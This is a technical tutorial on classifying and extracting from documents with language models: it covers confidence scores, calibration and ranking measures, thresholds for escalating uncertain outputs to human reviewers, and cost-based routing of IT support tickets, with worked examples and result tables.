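# Classifying and extracting from documents with generative models, and escalating uncertain outputs to people

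## Basic ideas: classification, confidence and escalation

A generative language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Most people meet these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them to sort existing documents or look something up in them. An accounts department wants the total from every invoice, a support desk wants every message in the right queue, and a cancer registry wants the tumour site from every pathology report. The output is short and usually either right or wrong. Since the models get some outputs wrong, an organisation may accept only the ones that look safe and send the rest to a person.

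### Choosing labels and filling schemas

Discriminative prediction means picking a label or value for an existing input. In classification, the answer comes from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "contract" and "complaint". In extraction, the answer fills a schema, a list of named fields that each have a type, such as date, number or text.

The older way to classify documents is to train a model on labelled examples. People assign the right category to hundreds or thousands of documents, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match theirs. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) explains that such a classifier directly learns the probability of each label given the text, written $P(y \mid x)$. With ten categories, it can return only ten probabilities that add up to one. The highest can serve as a measure of confidence, though not necessarily a trustworthy one.

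With a generative model, the user instead puts the categories in the prompt, with a description of each, the document, and an instruction to answer with one category. The user can add a category by adding a line to the prompt. Researchers call this approach zero-shot classification because the model sees no labelled examples of the task. It avoids the need to build a training set, which *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot methods, describes as often prohibitively expensive where the annotators must be experts.

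Whether accuracy suffers depends on the task. Summarising earlier work, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that trained classifiers tend to outperform even much larger prompted models once enough labelled data exists. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a trained classifier at judging sentiment, but the trained classifier beat most of them at assigning genre and topic, where the labels follow specific written guidelines. Many office categories look more like the genre case, since they follow an organisation's own rules, which a general model has never seen.

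Unlike a conventional classifier, a generative model has no built-in probability for each category. It assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and "billing", "Billing" and "billing issue" are three different texts, so recovering a probability for the category takes extra work. Its answer also isn't guaranteed to come from the allowed set of categories or, when extracting, from the document.

Software can restore part of that assurance. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* feature, for example, forces the model's text to follow a schema, so that it cannot omit a required field or invent a category outside the list. The schema guarantees only the form of the output. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example in which the source text has an invoice dated 12 February 2024 for 1,530.00 dollars. The output has every field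 in the expected format, with the right vendor and currency, but it gives the wrong total, 1530.50, and a date that does not exist, 2024-02-31.

Outputs can be valid in form far more often than they are correct in content. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave PDF documents and schemas to six models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 generation, which newer models have since replaced. For one type of document, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate on content was 12.5%. The benchmark separates omission (the model leaves out a value that the document contains), hallucination (the model supplies a value that the document does not contain) and misreading. A prompt that asks for a particular field encourages hallucination because, as *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) notes, the model will answer whether or not the field is clearly there.

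### Where a confidence score comes from

The system needs a confidence score for each output to decide which ones a person should see. The score is a number meant to show how likely the output is to be correct. Three kinds of score are in common use.

At each step, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The token log-probability score combines the logarithms of the probabilities for the tokens the model actually produced. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores about 0.88. This method requires access to the probabilities, but Goh and Mueller point out that Anthropic's interface does not expose them and that some OpenAI and Google reasoning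 models withhold them too. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got an error message to that effect.

Verbalized confidence is simpler. The model is prompted to give an answer and a probability that it is correct, which any model can do. These probabilities tend to be too high. According to *Position* (2026), which collects evidence of this, reinforcement learning (training by reward, now a standard step) can make them even less reliable.

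Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measuring how often the answers agree. If four of five runs return the same total, the score is 0.8. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute required. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) repeats the standard warning that a consistent answer is not always correct. A model that misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 may well do so in all five runs.

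A confidence score also has to describe the output that someone is about to accept. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of a bank statement, where high confidence in the characters of an amount implies little about whether the amount is a debit or a credit. Similarly, high confidence in each field doesn't guarantee high confidence in the whole document. If each of twenty fields has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole document has only about an 82% chance of being right.

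### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two quite different ways, and people often run them together.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the outputs that score 0.9, nine in ten should be correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

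$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Lonkar warns that calibration can be poor on one category of document even when the overall score is good.

Ranking is the ability of confidence scores to place correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

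Suppose a model reads the totals on ten invoices and gets five right. It gives each correct total a score of 0.97 and each wrong one 0.93. Every correct total scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate them perfectly. But the average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.45 with the usual ten bins. Anyone who trusted the scores would expect at most one error. If the model instead scored all ten totals at 0.5, its calibration would be perfect, but the scores would be useless for deciding which invoices to check.

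Real confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated but still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on general question answering. Verbalized confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, which is very poor, and an AUROC of 0.702, which is usable. They then measured the token probability of the same answers, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ECE was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308), but the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, a difference that a comparison on calibration alone would have missed.

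For escalation, poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration. With a labelled sample, one can fix the calibration by mapping a score of 0.97 to "nearly always right" and 0.93 to "nearly always wrong". But Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same items at the top, with the same errors among them. Improving the ranking takes new information, for instance from several models that disagree.

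### Thresholds, coverage and selective risk

Under the escalation rule, the system accepts an output if its score is at or above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it gives no final answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Document systems can apply the rule to each field separately. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), each value that Claude Sonnet 5 extracts has its own confidence and is accepted or sent for review separately.

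Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of items that the system accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes them as counts. If the system accepts $C$ correct and $E$ wrong outputs out of $N$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

Coverage and selective risk mean little separately, since a system can reach a very low selective risk by accepting almost nothing. Plotting both values at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats as the full picture of the trade-off. Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers selective risk, but Lonkar observes that this is not guaranteed, because the risk can rise if the most confident outputs include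 many errors.

A model's accuracy also limits what any threshold can do. Rabanser and Papernot describe an ideal score that ranks every correct output above every wrong one. With that score, a model that is 90% accurate could run at up to 90% coverage without errors, but every output accepted beyond that would be wrong.

The threshold is a practical choice that may start from a tolerable error rate, the number of reviewers, or the relative costs of errors and reviews. Lonkar recommends choosing it on one labelled sample and testing it once on another, so that it does not merely fit the first sample's quirks.

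### What the reviewer is asked to do

Escalation means sending an item on which the system abstains to a human reviewer. The reviewer either reads the document and decides from scratch, or sees the machine's answer and accepts or changes it, which is called verification. Verification is often quicker, but it introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

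In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used classifiers trained to detect animals in wildlife photographs. The classifiers were 97.8% accurate on the images they kept, but only 57.7% accurate on those they passed to people. The researchers then showed 198 online participants a set of these escalated images, chosen so that the classifier was right on exactly half. Participants were 58.4% accurate with no information about the classifier, and 61.9% accurate when told only that it had deferred. Seeing its prediction made them less accurate overall. On the images the classifier had got wrong, their accuracy fell to 41.9% when they saw only the prediction, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

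Without seeing any prediction, people were also less accurate on the images that the machine misclassified, getting 50.5% of them right, compared with 66.3% of the images it classified correctly. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated cases.

Even reviewers who decide from scratch may be influenced by the machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked which treatments they would start. On the decisions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians were 62% accurate working alone and 50% accurate when they saw the AI's answers. When the system withheld those answers and told clinicians it was deferring, they were 55% accurate, and the remaining gap from 62% could be chance.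 But they left out a needed treatment 42% of the time, against 31% when working alone, a statistically significant increase. Possibly they took the deferral as a sign that there was nothing to treat. Both experiments used trained classifiers and neither concerned paperwork, so the exact figures will not carry over to invoices, but it is probably still a mistake to assume that reviewers will be as accurate on escalated cases as they are when working without a machine.

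### A worked example

A model that is 90% accurate gets 100 of 1,000 documents wrong. If the system accepts the 700 outputs above its confidence threshold and 2% of them are wrong, it accepts 14 silent errors, which no reviewer sees. The remaining 300 documents go to reviewers and contain the other 86 errors. If the reviewers correct 80% of these, about 17 remain. Reviewing 300 documents therefore reduces the total from 100 errors to about 31.

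In this case, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the number of reviews at 300.

| Case | Silent errors | Errors sent to review | Left after review | Final total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 14 | 86 | 17 | 31 |
| Model 95% accurate, same share of its errors accepted | 7 | 43 | 9 | 16 |
| Score no better than chance | 70 | 30 | 6 | 76 |
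| Score ranks perfectly | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewers correct 50% | 14 | 86 | 43 | 57 |
| Reviewers correct 95% | 14 | 86 | 4 | 18 |

With the useless score, the model, reviewers and workload are the same as in the first row, but there are more than twice as many errors. Reviewers spend most of their time on documents the model already got right. Perfect ranking sends every mistake to a reviewer, but 20 errors still remain because reviewers miss one in five.

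The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. Lonkar lists such changes as a separate outcome to record, alongside errors that reviewers catch, errors they accept and cases they cannot settle. Of the 300 escalated documents, 214 were correct before review. If reviewers wrongly changed 5% of those 214, the total number of errors would rise from 31 to about 42.

Better reviewing cannot fix the 14 silent errors, and an organisation will not know how many there are unless it also checks some of the accepted documents. A random sample of 100 from the 700 would contain two errors on average, but about one such sample in nine would contain none.

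## Text classification: reading class probabilities from a language model

When a model labels a customer's message "billing", the label alone does not show whether "refund" was a close second. The model's token probabilities contain that information, but they need further processing to give a trustworthy probability for each category. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard method and a range of corrections on two open models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Newer models have replaced both, but the procedure is the same for any model whose probabilities the user can read.

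The experiments used five public datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. AG News has news articles in four categories, DBPedia has Wikipedia articles on 14 topics, and 20 Newsgroups has forum posts on 20 topics. Banking77, the closest to office work, has questions from a bank's customers labeled with 77 intents, some as similar as "Top up failed" and "Top up reverted".

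### Scoring each label

Estienne and colleagues did not let the model write freely. They supplied every possible answer in turn and computed how probable the model found it:

1. Write a prompt that contains the instruction and the document.
2. Append one label, and read the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens.
3. Add the logarithms of those probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities, to get a score for the whole label.
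4. Do this for every label, then divide each label's probability by the total.

If $p$ is the prompt for document $x$, and label $y_k$ has the text $a_k$ with $M_k$ tokens, then

$$P(a_k \mid p) = \prod_{m=1}^{M_k} P(a_{k,m} \mid a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,m-1},\, p), \qquad P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{P(a_k \mid p)}{\sum_{j} P(a_j \mid p)}$$

A language model classifying a news story about a chip maker's profits might give the three tokens of "Science and Technology" probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95, which multiply to a label score of 0.171. "Business", "World" and "Sports" are one token each and score 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. Dividing each score by the total of all four, 0.531, gives 0.56 for Business, 0.32 for Science and Technology, 0.09 for World and 0.02 for Sports.

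The method always returns a category from the list, so nobody has to interpret a reply such as "This looks like a business story". But the division discards the remaining 0.469 of the probability, which the model assigned to text other than the labels.

### How good the raw probabilities were

Estienne and colleagues measured the labels by their error rate and the probabilities by their cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct label. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is 0.7 if the correct label got a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it got 0.01. They then divided each measure by the score of a naive system that ignores the document. For the error rate, this system always picks the most common label, and for cross-entropy, it always gives each label's overall frequency as its probability. After this division,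 0 is a perfect score, and anything above 1 is worse than the naive system.

Llama's raw probabilities scored 0.80 on SST-2, 1.49 on AG News, 2.01 on DBPedia, 1.09 on 20 Newsgroups and 2.24 on Banking77. A score above 1 means the probabilities were worse than no information. Qwen did better on the two tasks with few labels, SST-2 (0.32) and AG News (0.78), but worse on Banking77 (3.62). Both models still chose labels better than a blind guess on every task, with error rates below 1. A threshold calculated from these raw probabilities and how harmful each kind of error is would have been set in the wrong place.

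The raw method probably looks worse in these tests than it would in an office, because only the SST-2 prompt named the possible answers. The AG News prompt asked for the article's category without listing the four categories, and the Banking77 prompt did not list the 77 intents. Without the list in the prompt, a model is less likely to give a high probability to the exact wording of the labels.

### Why the raw numbers mislead

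A language model gives some labels a higher probability than others regardless of the document's content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on the DBPedia task with equal numbers of articles on each topic, and it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose labels more often when their names were common on the web.

The prompt adds its own bias. Zhao and colleagues usually included a few solved examples in their prompts. With the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, reordering four example film reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive examples came first and one negative example came last, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

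Contextual calibration measures the bias toward particular labels and divides it out. The user runs the same prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and records the probability of each label. Since nothing in that input favours any label, any preference must come from the model and the prompt.

Suppose two labels score 0.03 and 0.01 on a document. Normalising gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the prediction is the first label. On an empty input, the same labels score 0.02 and 0.005. Relative to the empty input, the document multiplies the first label's score by 1.5 and the second's by 2. Normalising these ratios gives about 0.43 and 0.57, so the prediction changes to the second label.

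Zhao and colleagues' calibration method raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News from 43.9% to 73.9% with no labelled documents, either in the prompt or for calibration. It changed accuracy little on some other tasks. "Calibration" here means correcting an offset, as when someone zeroes a scale before use. Zhao and colleagues note in a footnote that they were not trying to match confidence to accuracy.

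The division also assumes that all labels are equally common, as Estienne and colleagues point out. If three quarters of an organisation's documents belong under the first label, the two ratios need weighting by 0.75 and 0.25. This gives about 0.69 and 0.31, so the first label again has the higher probability. An organisation that knows its usual mix of documents can make this adjustment without labelling any of them.

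Another distortion comes from synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used the question of what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". Their correction is also a division:

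$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:", used to measure how likely the wording is without the question. A rare phrase has a small denominator, which makes up for some of its low probability. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set.

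Two years later Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can matter at all. Even if all the probability outside the list belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, it could not change the answer as long as

$$1 - \sum_{k} P(a_k \mid p) \;<\; P(a_{\text{first}} \mid p) - P(a_{\text{second}} \mid p)$$

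The chip maker's story fails this test. Unlisted text has a total probability of 0.469, and Business leads Science and Technology by only 0.129, so Science and Technology could be the more likely category if enough of the unlisted probability is on "Technology" or "Tech".

Listing the answers in the prompt is a simple fix. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that synonyms could then have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets, using models trained to follow instructions and prompts with two solved examples. For models that benefited from seeing the list, adding Holtzman and colleagues' division generally lowered accuracy. Listing the answers hurt some older models that had only learned to continue text, but few organisations would use them today. The 2021 corrections are mainly of historical interest where the prompt can hold every label, though running the prompt with an empty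 input is still a quick way to see which labels it favours.

### Fitting a correction to labelled documents

A few dozen labelled documents allow a more direct repair. Estienne and colleagues took the normalised probabilities $q_k$ and adjusted them with a scale $\alpha$ and a separate shift $\beta_k$ for each label:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k^{\,\alpha}\, e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,\alpha}\, e^{\beta_j}}$$

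A program chooses the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta_k$ that give the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled documents. Contextual calibration uses the same formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_k$ equal to minus the logarithm of the label's probability when the input is empty.

Temperature scaling is the version with no shifts, and with $\alpha = 1/T$:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

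A temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. At $T = 2$, for example, 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that simply adjusting the temperature corrects much of the overconfidence of modern neural networks.

Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first, so it cannot correct a model that predicts "book" too often. It can change the order in which documents go to reviewers, but only when there are more than two labels. Suppose one document scores 0.64 on its top label and 0.01 on each of 36 others, while another scores 0.60 on one label and 0.40 on a second. At $T = 2$, the first document's top score drops to 0.18 and the second's only to 0.55, so their order reverses.

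Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the correction, except that higher confidence should never mean lower accuracy. Sort $n$ labelled outputs from least to most confident, and let $z_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The corrected scores $m_i$ are the solution of

$$\min_{m_1 \le m_2 \le \dots \le m_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - m_i)^2$$

Suppose four outputs with confidence 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 turn out wrong, right, wrong and right. The middle two are out of order because the one with higher confidence is wrong, so isotonic regression gives both their average, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The final score of 1 is based on a single document, which is why isotonic regression needs far more labelled data than fitting a single temperature does. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lists isotonic regression among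 the classic methods, but Estienne and colleagues did not test it.

They tested fine-tuning, which means training the model itself further on the labelled documents. They used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training only a small number of added parameters. The table gives their results for Llama, with cross-entropy first and error rate second, both relative to the naive system.

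| Dataset | Labelled documents | Raw | Scale and shifts | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 32 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.18 |
| SST-2 | 512 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.15 |
| AG News | 32 | 1.49 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.17 |
| AG News | 512 | 1.49 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
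| DBPedia | 56 | 2.01 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| DBPedia | 896 | 2.01 / 0.58 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80 | 1.09 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,280 | 1.09 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Banking77 | 154 | 2.24 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.05 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Banking77 | 2,464 | 2.24 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |

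The scale and shifts need very little data to provide most of their benefit. On Banking77, they reduced cross-entropy from 2.24 to 0.60 with an average of two documents per intent, and only to 0.48 with sixteen times as many. Temperature scaling alone, applied to the raw probabilities, did significantly worse. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the problem came from the label frequencies implicit in the model's probabilities, which only the shifts can correct.

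Fine-tuning made the predicted labels much more accurate, but it could make the probabilities worse. After fine-tuning on 32 film reviews, the relative error rate fell from 0.54 to 0.18 (from about 27% wrong to about 9% on this evenly split dataset), but the cross-entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.00. The model had fitted its few examples too closely and become overconfident on new ones. A single temperature corrected most of this, and adding shifts didn't help further because fine-tuning had already taught the model how common each label was.

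Fitting the temperature requires documents that the model has not trained on, because the fine-tuned model already looks well calibrated on its training documents. Setting documents aside permanently would waste scarce labels, so Estienne and colleagues fine-tuned on 70% of the documents, fitted the temperature on the other 30%, then fine-tuned again from the start on all the documents and kept the earlier temperature.

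They write that this combination gave the best results of all the adaptation methods for every dataset, size and measure, but their figures for Qwen include an exception. On film reviews, the raw model had a cross-entropy of 0.32, and the combination worsened it to 0.53 with 32 labelled reviews. Fine-tuning without the temperature gave 0.45. Adapting a model with so few documents can worsen probabilities that were already good, so it is worth measuring the raw ones first.

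The corrections are also specific to the prompt and the kind of document used to produce them. Estienne and colleagues tested them only with the same prompt and kind of document, and expect the probabilities to get worse if either changes. They did not simulate escalation, so their results do not show how many errors a reviewer would have caught.

### When the model would have written something else

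As a shortcut, many evaluations give each option a letter and take the letter with the highest probability of being the first token of the reply as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this answer with what six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families wrote. They trained a separate classifier to read the replies, and asked the models each opinion question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

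On the opinion questions, the smallest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter disagreed with its written answer up to 66.2% of the time. For the largest Llama 2 model, the disagreement rate was as low as 13.3%. On the knowledge questions, which have a right answer, the rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. That model was 41.0% accurate when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by its first letters.

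Some of the disagreement arose because the models began with a word such as "Sure" or declined to answer. In those cases the letter probabilities describe a reply the model was unlikely to give. The prompt also affected the first-letter choice. When it included "C" as a sample answer, the largest Llama 2 model's first-letter choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told it to begin with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

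A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers when the researchers varied the questions. The two were about equally robust in the one model whose first-token answers matched its written ones.

These models date from 2023, and the larger ones in the study had fewer mismatches between their scores and their written answers. Wang and colleagues did not test scoring whole labels, which is a somewhat different method, but they suspect it has similar problems. An organisation can check its own model by having it write answers for a few hundred documents and counting how often the top-scoring label differs from the written answer. When the two differ, the score does not measure confidence in the answer the organisation is about to accept.

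### What changes when the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which largely breaks this method. The label's probability then depends on the reasoning as well as the document, and the reasoning has usually already determined the label. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

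Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the effect in three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether messages were safe, and the researchers sampled 64 replies to each item. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the replies, depending on model and task, the model gave its final label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was correct.

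Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different label, taken from another item. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability therefore mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label, and is weak evidence that the reasoning is right. The researchers did not report how well the remaining differences, such as that between 0.995 and 0.9999, rank correct answers above wrong ones, so those differences may still be slightly useful.

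In principle, the probability of a label is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

If the last factor is always close to 0 or 1, a single reply shows almost nothing about the average. Sampling several replies and averaging is then nearly the same as counting how often each label appears, a method called self-consistency.

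Longer reasoning does not seem to improve calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and became more overconfident with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where it did not improve their accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) makes two separate estimates. Before reasoning, it estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and afterwards, whether the particular answer is correct. Deciding whether to escalate an answer requires the second estimate.

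For many classification tasks, the simplest solution may be to skip the reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 safety decisions to give the label directly, and it reached 88.1% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.039. When they used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason first, accuracy was 88.8% and calibration error was 0.107. On the multiple-choice questions, reasoning raised accuracy more, from 81.3% to 83.8%, but calibration error was again more than twice as high. They also tried a training method that pushes the final label's probability towards an even split whenever the answer is wrong, which lowered calibration error on the safety task from 0.107 to 0.071 with nearly the same accuracy.

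### Which interfaces return the probabilities

Some deployed models provide token probabilities, but access is limited. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) goes too far in treating them as unavailable. OpenAI instructs developers in its guide *Using GPT-6* to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so an OpenAI customer who wants token probabilities has to use a less capable model with its reasoning off.

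Label scoring also requires probabilities for the labels that the model did not choose. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who turned reasoning off could get the probability of each token that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Another forum report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, says that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of probabilities whenever the developer enforced a schema, while GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities with the schema enforced. A team may therefore have to choose between enforcing a schema and getting a confidence score.

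Even when the list of alternatives is usable, it covers only one token at a time. "Top up failed" and "Top up reverted" begin the same way, so the alternatives for the first token cannot separate them. Giving each category a one-token code, as Yaldiz and colleagues did with letters, avoids this problem but brings back the risk that the model favours a particular letter, and a list of 20 alternatives would still be too short to cover 77 intents.

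Anthropic's interface does not expose token probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that the OpenAI-compatible interface did not support them. The thread does not cover Google's native interface. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers avoids these limits, because it can read the probability of any label, including those the model would never have written.

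## Support tickets: setting the threshold from costs

One way to set an escalation threshold is to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review.

When an employee reports that a laptop won't start or asks for access to a folder, the ticket has to reach the right IT team. A ticket sent to the wrong team waits until somebody notices, and then still needs sorting. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) set the cost of a correct automatic routing at 0, sorting by a person at 1 and a wrong routing at 5, then tested when automatic routing was worth it. These costs are illustrative, and a real helpdesk would have to estimate its own.

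### The break-even point

The rule for choosing between an automatic answer and a review comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow designed a recogniser with one channel for each character and another for rejection. Each kind of outcome had a cost, and the machine chose the option with the lowest expected cost. A second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

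Suppose an output has probability $q$ of being correct, an error costs $L$, and a review costs $c$ and always gives the right answer. Accepting the output has an expected cost of $(1-q)L$, so the system should accept it when

$$(1-q)L \le c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, the threshold is $1 - 2/100 = 0.98$. An output with a 97% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 3, so reviewing it is cheaper. At 99%, the expected error cost is 1, so accepting it is cheaper. With Gupta's costs, the threshold is $1 - 1/5 = 0.80$.

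The rule depends only on whether an output's probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The score therefore has to be accurate mainly near the threshold. That is still hard to check when the threshold is 0.98, because it means distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 3% one, and 100 labelled outputs would contain on average only two errors at the first rate and three at the second.

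Costs can be hard to state, for example when an error harms someone and a review takes ten minutes of staff time. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for accepted outputs (some methods can guarantee this statistically), or set the share of outputs sent for review to match the time reviewers have. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to accept the outputs with the lowest expected cost of error, up to some cut-off. An organisation can also choose the threshold by the quality of the machine's and reviewers' combined output.

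### What the threshold saved

Gupta used a public set of 47,837 tickets in eight categories, including Hardware, Access, HR Support and Miscellaneous. The main classifier was logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here weighs the words and word pairs in each ticket. Gupta trained it on 33,486 tickets, chose its threshold on another 4,784, and tested the result on the remaining 9,567.

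| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Accuracy on those tickets | Cost per ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (route everything) | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

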